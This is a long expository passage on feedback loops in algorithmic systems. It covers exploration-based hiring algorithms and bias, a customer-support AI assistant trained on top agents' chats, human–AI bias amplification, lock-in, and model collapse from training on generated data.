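By these estimates, a firm that switched from recruiters to updated supervised learning would triple its hiring yield (the share of interviews that end in a hire) but more than halve the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants. Switching from recruiters to UCB would achieve most of the gain in yield and more than double that share. Li and colleagues also tried updated supervised learning with a quota that matched the racial makeup of interviewees to that of applicants, but its yield was only about 10%. They suggest that a fixed quota selects too many minority candidates in weeks when few are strong and too few in weeks when many are.

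### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The recruiters' 10% is a count, but the algorithms' yields are estimates, because the algorithms often chose people whom the firm did not interview. Li and colleagues estimated these yields by giving extra weight to similar people who did get interviews. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants of a type that recruiters interviewed 5% of the time, and the firm interviewed five of them and hired two. Each of the five stands in for 20 people, so the estimate is that the firm would have hired 40 if it had interviewed all 100.

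This goes wrong if the recruiters picked the best five for reasons missing from the data. They did see some details that the algorithms didn't, such as the exact college rather than its rank. Li and colleagues could check for this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the people chosen by strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

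A second check used only applicants the firm had interviewed. Li and colleagues built a model of the recruiters' preferences and compared its top half of candidates with UCB's. The firm hired 17% of the candidates who were only in UCB's top half, and 6% of those who were only in the recruiters' model's top half. This comparison avoids guessing how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, but it doesn't count the recruiters' earlier work in rejecting hopeless applicants.

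The third check covered borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired about 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. This gap is much smaller than the one between 27% and 10%, and the published margins of error are wide enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence that the algorithms rank candidates better than recruiters do is fairly good, but the estimate that they would nearly triple the yield depends on extrapolating to applicants the firm never interviewed.

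### How fast each algorithm noticed a change

The main comparison covers only 16 months, and an algorithm could learn from its choices only when recruiters had interviewed the same people. Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations with the real applicants but invented their interview results. In one, a Black applicant's chance of being hired after an interview began 2018 at its real average and rose steadily to 100% by the end of the year, while everyone else's chance stayed the same. To measure each algorithm's progress, they had its versions from various dates in 2018 choose from the same pool of people, those who applied in early 2019.

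Black applicants made up just over 1% of the static model's selections on every date, because no new results entered its training data. The updated model adjusted slowly, because it selected few Black applicants for interviews and so gained little data on their successes. In April 2018 a Black applicant had a 3% chance of an interview under the updated model and a 10% chance under UCB. By then, if the starting rate was about 10%, the firm would have hired roughly a third of new Black applicants after an interview, compared with about a tenth of everyone else.

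UCB was faster because the bonus led it to interview more Black applicants before it had any evidence that they had improved. Their results then raised its predictions. In 2020 Li and colleagues reported that UCB always chose Black applicants after about 800 candidates, or a couple of months. This seems inconsistent with the 10% figure for April. The firm interviewed about 5% of applicants, and 9% were Black, so an algorithm that chose only Black applicants would have given each of them a better than even chance of an interview. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues make the safer claim that UCB chose almost exclusively Black applicants by the end of the simulation.

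Exploration did not speed up the response to every change in applicant quality. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), a version with a longer appendix, repeated the exercise for other groups. When White or Asian applicants improved, the updated model's predictions rose quickly because it was already selecting many of them for interviews. UCB's predictions also rose quickly, but its bonuses kept some interviews going to other groups. When Black or Hispanic applicants became weaker, UCB continued to select a few of them for interviews after its predictions for them had fallen.

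These simulations are extreme, since no real group's success rate climbs to 100% within a year. But they show why regular retraining may not prevent lock-in. A firm that retrains its model every week but interviews only the people the model already rates highly can take a long time to discover that the model was wrong about everyone else.

### When the firm's own verdict is the measure of quality

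The study counts an applicant as good if the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted. But interviewers may be biased too, and exploration at the résumé stage doesn't correct for that. Suppose 30% of interviewees from every group deserve a job, but interviewers turn down half the deserving candidates from one group. The records would then show a success rate of 15% for that group and 30% for everyone else. Exploration would only add more data supporting the 15% rate, so the algorithm would wrongly rank the group lower as the exploration bonus shrank.

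The company's figures are consistent with this possibility. Black and Hispanic applicants received about 9% of interviews in the test period but made up under 5% of hires across the whole data set, so they seem to have succeeded in interviews about half as often as the average candidate. Weaker applications, biased interviewers or competing offers could all explain that. Li and colleagues got similar results when they predicted offers alone, which rules out differences in who accepts, but interviewers also decide who gets an offer, so their bias could still affect those results.

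Job performance would be a more independent signal, but the firm had little data on it. Of nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, only 296 had performance ratings. In a small sample of hires, those favored by the recruiters' model were less likely to get a top rating, and those with high UCB scores were more likely to be promoted. Li and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because the sample includes only people who passed every stage of hiring. Managers' ratings and promotions can also have the same biases as interviews.

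### Who pays for exploration

Someone who gets an interview because of an exploration bonus may spend days preparing for a job that the algorithm predicts they won't get. Interview slots are also limited, so another applicant with a better predicted chance loses one. What the firm learns mainly benefits later applicants.

By the 2025 estimates, UCB would produce five fewer hires per 100 interviews than updated supervised learning, but 17 more than the recruiters. An unsuccessful interview is a fairly small harm next to an automatic rejection that nobody checks. A lender or hospital that explored in the same way could leave people with debts they can't repay or with worse treatment, so the case for exploration in hiring doesn't automatically apply there.

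Using race to calculate the bonus also raises a legal problem, because American employment law restricts treating applicants differently by race. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of UCB's choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10%. Most of the bonuses then went to Asian applicants with unusual education or work histories, and the Asian share of UCB's choices rose from 43% to 63%.

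Language models offer a cheaper way to learn about more people, by interviewing applicants before a recruiter decides. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this in two field experiments at a recruitment platform, reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. Candidates shortlisted with the help of AI interviews passed a final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The human interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. The margins of error are wide, and the one for the 20-point result includes zero. Two of the researchers list an affiliation with micro1, a recruiting company. 75% of the people invited to an AI interview didn't complete it, so the firm still learned nothing about most of them. Aka and colleagues conclude that the method shifts the burden of screening from firms to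 applicants.

### Evidence from systems in use

*Hiring as Exploration* was not a live trial, and its search of industry surveys found no firm that used an exploring algorithm. Evidence from deployed software therefore mostly concerns models that learn from people a firm has already chosen. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games.

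For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. This is an extreme form of selective labels, because the model doesn't even compare good employees with bad ones.

Across all jobs combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a gap too small to trigger scrutiny under American guidelines. But those guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues found that in about 11% of the 772 positions with enough data, the software recommended Black applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for the most favored group, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove them from every model. The study doesn't establish whether the makeup of the employers' existing staff caused the gaps.

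It also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. When employers make independent mistakes, someone wrongly rejected by one firm may get a job at another. Shared software makes that less likely, which limits one of the few ways anyone could learn that the first rejection was a mistake.

General-purpose language models have biases that don't come from the employer's records. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen of them as résumé screeners. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White applicants by about 2 percentage points, while every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces such effects to the training that developers add after a model has learned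 from general text. An employer that replaces its own model with a general one may therefore exchange its old bias for the developer's, which can change direction when a new version comes out.

An employer that starts with a general model can still create a feedback loop if it later trains the model on the people it shortlists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, includes one on whether employers reuse shortlists this way. It gives the example of a shortlist for technical jobs with few women on it, which leads to even fewer women on later shortlists.

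## A customer support assistant trained on the firm's best conversations

A company can see how most of its customer support conversations turn out, but it learns little about the job applicants it rejects. Support is therefore a better setting than hiring for learning from past practice. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined a large company that gave its support staff an AI assistant trained on the company's own chats. The study is the strongest case for learning from an organization's records, but it also gives a reason to worry about later versions of such an assistant.

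The company, a Fortune 500 firm, sold business software to small American companies. Most of its support agents worked in the Philippines, and chats took about 40 minutes on average, mostly spent finding out what was wrong. An outside AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

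### Choosing which conversations to learn from

The AI company fine-tuned the model on chats labeled with outcomes, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024, manuscript). It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Further training favored replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right documentation.

Selecting good examples in this way can give a very different result from copying everything. A firm might have 1,000 old chats about the same error message. In 700 of them, the agent told the customer to reinstall the program, which worked half the time. In the other 300, the agent first asked about the customer's settings, which led to a solution 90% of the time. A model that copies the most common reply suggests reinstalling. Keeping only the successful chats doesn't change this, because 350 of them involve reinstalling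 and only 270 involve asking about settings.

The developer has to compare success rates or give more weight to chats from the agents who do best. If top performers handled 200 of the 270 successful chats with the question, and 50 of the 350 with reinstalling, counting their chats three times gives 670 examples of the question and 450 of reinstalling. St George's, by contrast, copied its panel's judgments without checking them against how students later did. But selection can only spread a good practice that someone already follows, so if even the best agents never ask about settings, reweighting old chats won't teach the assistant to ask.

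Someone also has to decide what counts as good. The company measured how long chats took, what share of problems agents solved, and whether customers would recommend the agent. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting performance targets made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The assistant therefore learned to do more of what the company already rewarded. An agent who spends ten extra minutes explaining a fault so the customer can fix it next time looks slow by these measures.

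One measure of support quality can also improve while another doesn't. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Agents with access identified customers' problems 7.9% faster and got slightly higher ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as other agents' customers. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change the company's rules on what agents could offer. A firm that chose its training examples by customer ratings alone might teach its assistant to be pleasant without solving more problems.

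### What the assistant changed

The American company first tried its assistant on a small group in August 2020, then introduced it gradually, mainly that fall and winter. Only two people trained the agents, and the budget was limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. In an average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January. Of the 5,172 agents in the study, 1,636 used the assistant at some point.

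Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how much each agent's performance changed after getting access to the assistant with how much performance changed over the same months among agents without access. They also allowed for experience, since new agents improve anyway. Managers chose which agents got access first, which could have biased the comparison if they favored agents who were about to improve. A second analysis, based on when each agent's team first got access, found gains at least as large.

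Before the assistant, agents solved about 1.97 problems an hour. Access to it raised that by 0.30, or 15%. (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had estimated 14% in a 2023 version of the paper.) The gain came mostly from speed, since the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed on average. Productivity rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents but did not rise significantly among the most skilled fifth. Agents with two months of experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who did not.

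The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Any agent can reset a password, but few have dealt with an unusual tax question more than once or twice. The company had handled enough chats about such problems to train a model on them, so the assistant gave each agent the benefit of colleagues' experience.

Technical failures sometimes stopped the assistant for a few minutes or hours, which made it possible to test whether agents had learned anything or were just copying. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was small after one month of use and larger after three. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

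This suggests that the assistant taught agents skills they kept, at least in the short run. The evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had data only on how long chats took during outages, not on whether agents solved as many problems.

### Why later versions might have less to learn from

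The most skilled agents solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems after they got the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet they followed its suggestions more often over time, at about the same pace as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents, or that they found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one.

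The AI company kept training the assistant on top agents' chats. If those agents write fewer replies of their own, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a long-run concern but did not find that it had happened. Agents who got access later, and so started with a more recently updated model, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers a short period, and average gains could stay steady even if the assistant was getting worse at handling new problems.

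One accidental safeguard was that the assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, so agents still had to work out their own answers to new problems. Typically, 30 to 40% of chats contained no suggestions. The greater risk may be with familiar problems, where an acceptable answer already exists and nobody looks for a better one. This would be what Levitt and March called a competency trap. The company's products were also fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, an assistant could promote "outdated practices" from old chats.

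The Alibaba experiment found a similar decline among top agents, but the cause seems to be different. Ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The overall gain was only 0.04 points, which is hard to reconcile with such large effects in each group, so the exact size of those effects is uncertain. Top agents used suggestions in only about 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest group, and were no less selective about which ones they used. Ni and colleagues therefore found little evidence that these agents relied too much on the assistant. They think it disrupted top agents' work, because those who used it spent more time away in other customers' chats and took longer to reply.

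If that explanation is right, top agents' chats may become worse training examples without becoming less original, and the firm could help by changing how agents handle several chats at once. If top agents are instead accepting second-best replies, the firm has to give them a reason to write better ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest paying people for contributions to training, since a top agent's work now helps the assistant as well as the customer. One manager told them that some support centers already have skilled staff review suggestions and write better alternatives.

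Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that workers may also hold back what they know if they expect a firm to use it against them. In their hypothetical example, a support agent replaces a poor AI reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The firm could log the correction, turn it into a training example, fine-tune the model on it, and later build a new assistant from the result. Each step would make the agent's contribution harder to trace or undo.

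Economists have modeled a similar problem for society as a whole. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people who work things out for themselves also add to a common stock of knowledge, and better AI advice gives them less reason to make the effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort sharply enough, general knowledge can eventually disappear in the model, even though each person still gets good advice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique, rejects the more catastrophic reading but accepts that the underlying problem is real. Both papers conclude that better ways of pooling human knowledge would help.

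### How people pick up a model's errors

The outage results suggest that agents learned good habits from the assistant, but people can learn a model's mistakes in the same way. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

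Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgments, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. A second group of people then did the task with the model. They answered first, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last of six rounds with it, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the model's were "more sad".

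People who learned from other people did not become more biased. The model's answers and the participants' belief that they came from a model both seem to have mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the model was another person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55% in the last round.

The model exaggerated the bias because people's judgments were inconsistent. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad," and its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same slight tilt, the model gave the more common answer, "more sad," for every set. For a support desk, cleaner examples can therefore keep a small shared error from growing, which is another reason to choose training chats by their results.

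The experiments also support the optimistic side of the case. When people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased and underestimated its influence on them.

The face experiment covers only one pass from people to a model and back to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train another model on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error would have kept growing. They also don't establish how long the effect lasts after people stop working with the model.

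### When a model and its users count the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the exchange continues indefinitely. They use "lock-in" to mean a belief becoming dominant and practically irreversible in a whole population, whether or not an organization's systems are responsible. Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user regularly gets new evidence, which is noisy but right on average. The AI learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from the AI.

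The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and users give the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. Suppose there are 100 users, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2. If the AI passes on one unit of confidence, each user adds 0.2 units to their own. The AI then learns from all 100 users and adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 units. The original unit has doubled without any new information.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

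(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

New evidence arrives at a steady rate while the recycled confidence grows exponentially, so early errors end up outweighing everything the users learn later. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. The group goes wrong because people treat repeated opinions as independent evidence, as in the cascade among judges.

The result depends on nobody correcting for this double counting. A support desk could correct for it by recording which replies agents wrote themselves and training mainly on those. It can also check whether a reply solved the problem, which is more informative than checking whether agents and the assistant agree. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people could both counter lock-in, but their mathematical model includes neither.

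The researchers looked for signs of this loop in a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT on a public website. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. After each of three switches to a newer version, the trend in diversity turned downward on their main measure. They interpret this as early evidence that models trained on newer human data narrow what people talk about.

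The other results are mixed. Over the full period, diversity on these topics fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. For one of the three switches, most alternative measures showed no significant decline. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

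This is observational evidence, so something else that changed around the same dates could explain the declines. Qiu and colleagues don't yet know why diversity fell or whether OpenAI trained the newer versions on conversations from this website, although they argue that similar conversations elsewhere would have the same effect. Less varied messages don't show that anyone came to believe something false, or that people would have trouble changing their minds. The hypothesis is plausible but unproven, and the authors call for randomized experiments.

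Research from 2026 has begun to examine which kinds of feedback do the most harm, though much of it is still theoretical. In a simulation of 100 writers, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that language became uniform faster when developers kept retraining a shared model on writing it had helped produce. Personalizing the model preserved more variety across the group. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalization, because each user can still get stuck in a private loop with their own model. Both can be right, since a group may stay varied even if none of its members change their minds.

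Keeping people involved may help too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better.

How often a company retrains its assistant also matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a model that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the model updates too quickly, no way of weighting the training data improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. Slower updating makes such an improvement possible. Separate models for particular topics or groups help in every setting they consider. A company might therefore do better with one assistant for billing and another for technical faults, each retrained only occasionally.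 But a change in refund policy would then take longer to reach the assistants.

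## What happens when models are trained on their own outputs

When a support agent sends a reply suggested by an AI assistant, the firm's records then include a message that a model wrote, and the next version of the assistant may learn from it. The same thing can happen with decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to read each claim and draft a letter granting or refusing it. A caseworker signs the letter or changes it, and the office files it under the caseworker's name. Two years later, a developer trains a new model on the signed letters. Wherever the caseworker signed without checking, the new model learns from the old model's output as if it were a human decision.

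Researchers have mostly studied an extreme version of this loop, in which each model learns from the previous model's uncorrected output. They call the resulting decline "model collapse."

### The experiment behind the term

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

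In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations became the training set for the next model, whose output was used to train the one after that, and so on.

The researchers measured performance by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on their predecessors' text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each new training set also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits in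 different colors.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably made the problem worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so each training set favored typical text from the start. The output also contained many repeated phrases, but discouraging repetition made later models perform even worse.

### Why rare rulings disappear first

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error: samples are finite, models may be too simple for the data, and training is imperfect. Finite sampling matters most, and it alone can cause collapse even if each model copies its training data perfectly.

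Suppose the benefits office makes a hardship exception in 1% of cases, and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 200 cases. The chance that the sample contains no exceptions is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A model trained on such a sample has no exceptions to learn from. If that model then produces all the training data for the next one, exceptions cannot return.

Even if the first sample includes a few exceptions, their share changes by chance in every round. If each model copies the proportions in its sample and generates 200 new cases, exceptions have a slightly better than even chance of disappearing within five rounds and about a 70% chance within ten. Eventually only one kind of ruling is left. The chance that a given kind is the one left equals its original share, so exceptions, which start at 1%, have a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of replacing every other ruling.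 In Pierson's urn, by contrast, every old ball stays in, so the mix of colors settles somewhere between all one color and all the other.

Larger samples are less likely to miss rare rulings, but they can still miss the rarest ones. A sample of 10,000 cases will almost certainly include a type of ruling that occurs in 1% of cases, but it has about a 37% chance of missing one that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

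Dollar amounts lose variety in a similar way. Suppose the office's awards follow a normal distribution. Each round, a developer uses maximum likelihood to estimate the average and variance from 100 awards, then generates the next 100 from those estimates. The variance estimate is 1% too low on average because it measures the spread around the sample's own average instead of the true average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

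A few runs in which the spread grows by chance pull that average up. A typical run keeps about 13% of the variance, which reduces the standard deviation from $50 to about $18. A developer can correct the estimate so that the expected variance stays the same, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any one run still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

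Both calculations assume that each model learns only from its predecessor's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data in this way with accumulating it, which means keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it.

Researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here means the data at the start. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, each generation got worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the output was added to the earlier data, later models did as well as before or better. Adding output also enlarges the training set, so the researchers ran a control in which the set grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

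Models that generate the shapes of molecules followed the same pattern. In models that generate pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit. In round i, the new output makes up 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error depends on the square of that share. The table sets the error added in the first round to 1.

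| Training data | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each round | 1 | 100 | none |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 1/i | 5.2 | none |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1/i² | 1.63 | 1.64 |

### How much new data is enough

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse or only limits the damage. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, hold that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that a collapsed model almost never recovers. Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided collapse if its error stays below some limit, but someone who expects a model to keep improving as its data grow would call a permanent error a failure.

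Studies of diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, also have mixed results. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that output stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data were fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one source of error is enough to cause progressive drift, even when every round includes some fresh data.

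Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when accumulation leads to the right answer in a simple case. Each round, a developer adds a batch of data to the pool and re-estimates a normal distribution from everything in it. Some of the batch is real and the rest comes from the current model, but nothing marks which is which. Let αₜ be the generated share of the batch in round t, nₜ the size of the batch, and Nₜ₊₁ the size of the pool once the batch is in it. The estimates approach the truth if, and only if, the sum

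Σ (1 − αₜ) × nₜ / Nₜ₊₁

grows without limit as the rounds continue. Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of that round's new real data.

If every batch is the same size, nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly 1/t. When 10% of each batch is real, the sum is about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, so the estimates eventually become accurate. They also become accurate if the real share falls towards zero slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/ln t. If it falls in proportion to 1/√t, the sum levels off and some error remains permanently. With no new real data, the mean squared error of the estimated average stays between one and two times its starting value.

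But the error can take a very long time to shrink. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, it shrinks much more slowly. Halving the mean squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly and found that it improved more slowly as the generated share rose. When that share was large, the model eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

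### When people choose which outputs to keep

In these experiments, all of a model's output goes into the next training set. Staff who choose between drafts, or reject some of them, change what the next model learns. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this choice by giving each possible output x a reward r(x), which represents how much people like it. Someone who sees K outputs picks output k with probability

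e^(r(xₖ)) / [e^(r(x₁)) + ... + e^(r(x_K))].

If each new model learns only from the chosen outputs, the average reward rises towards its maximum and variety in the reward disappears.

Suppose the benefits model drafts two letters for every claim. At first, half its letters are brief and half explain the decision at length. When a caseworker gets one of each, they choose the brief one 60% of the time, perhaps because it is quicker to check. Brief letters then make up 55% of the signed letters in the first round. If each new model copies the mix in the letters it learned from, the share reaches about 74% after five rounds and 89% after ten, and continues towards 100%. Repeated training amplifies the caseworkers' preference, which stays at 60% throughout. If original records made up half of every training set, brief letters would settle at about 55%.

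Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image model on its own small pictures of ten kinds of object, keeping those that a separate model rated most likely to show an airplane. Within ten rounds, almost all the image model's pictures showed airplanes. When they instead kept the pictures that the separate model was most confident about, whatever the object, the numbers of each kind still became increasingly unequal, because some kinds were easier to recognize than others. An office might see the same effect if caseworkers favor drafts that are easy to approve. Mixing in real pictures kept the numbers roughly equal, although the average confidence still rose.

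Adding real data may not protect a model if someone deliberately manipulates the selection of training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model from this manipulation.

Training only on outputs that worked can also fail. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) had a coding model clear disposable files from a computer. An attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5% of those files, left protected files alone and kept the system usable. Each round, the researchers trained a new copy of the same base model on successful attempts from up to three recent rounds, plus 500 fixed examples. With standard fine-tuning, success became so rare that the process ran out of training data after six to eight rounds. Another method, which gave less weight to words to which the model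 assigned low probability and penalized the model for moving away from the base model, reached a 92.3% success rate after ten rounds.

The same records could produce a weak model or a much better one, depending on the training method. In round six, models trained with one of the weaker methods succeeded 22.2% of the time. When Ng and Dodgson trained new models on the same data with the best method, the success rate was 66.8%. The study covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that an organization with a poor model need not discard the records used to train it.

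Ng and Dodgson also point out that old behavior can persist after the data it came from is removed. They dropped each round's records from the training sets after three rounds, but a behavior could survive if newer models repeated it in successful attempts. An office that deletes records from before a policy change may therefore keep the old practice if its model has been repeating it since the change.

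### Errors that fall on particular groups

Signed drafts differ from most collapse experiments because new claims keep arriving from real people, and only the decisions come from the model. The closest match is an experiment in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, where Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of models to sort pictures into categories. Each model learned from new pictures drawn from a fixed source and labeled by the model before it.

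The researchers colored two sets of digit images to create a majority and a minority group. Over 40 generations, accuracy on these images fell by 10 to 15%, and the gaps between the groups grew, both in how often the model gave the favorable answer and in its error rates. On a set of faces, accuracy at telling men from women fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, but this is weak evidence because 57% is already close to chance.

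Wyllie and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment in which successive models generated the pictures as well as the labels. With one set of celebrity photographs, grouped by gender, the minority group's share of the generated pictures eventually fell to zero. Using real data for half of each training set slowed the decline.

When the researchers compared each classifier only with the previous classifier's labels, it appeared nearly 100% accurate, with no gap in error rates between groups. A benefits office that tests its new model on last year's signed letters could get a similarly reassuring result. The test at St George's had the same weakness, but the program's scores at least had to match grades that people gave.

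How fast bias grows depends partly on how a model turns what it has learned into decisions. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If a model refuses similar applicants at random, at the rate in its records, that rate stays the same. But if it always gives the most likely answer, it can refuse all of them because most were refused before, as in the earlier lending example. The next model then has no approvals of such applicants to learn from.

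Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias can grow before the usual measures show anything wrong. They trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies, then repeatedly on biographies it had written. In each round they asked it to identify people's professions from real biographies. A score for the gap between its accuracy on men and on women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

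However, the study measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which may simply have become more predictable. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%. In another version of the experiment, where the model saw three real biographies before writing each new one, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. The study supports the narrower point that an improving average score can hide a growing bias.

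### What carries over to organizations

*Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the closed technical loop studied in collapse research with social loops, in which people or institutions choose which machine-made text persists. Drafts that a model writes and a person signs fall somewhere between the two. An organization that retrains once a year on thousands of records is unlikely to see its letters degrade into nonsense. It could more easily lose something like the hardship exception. Claimants in hardship would keep applying, but the model would no longer draft the ruling they need.

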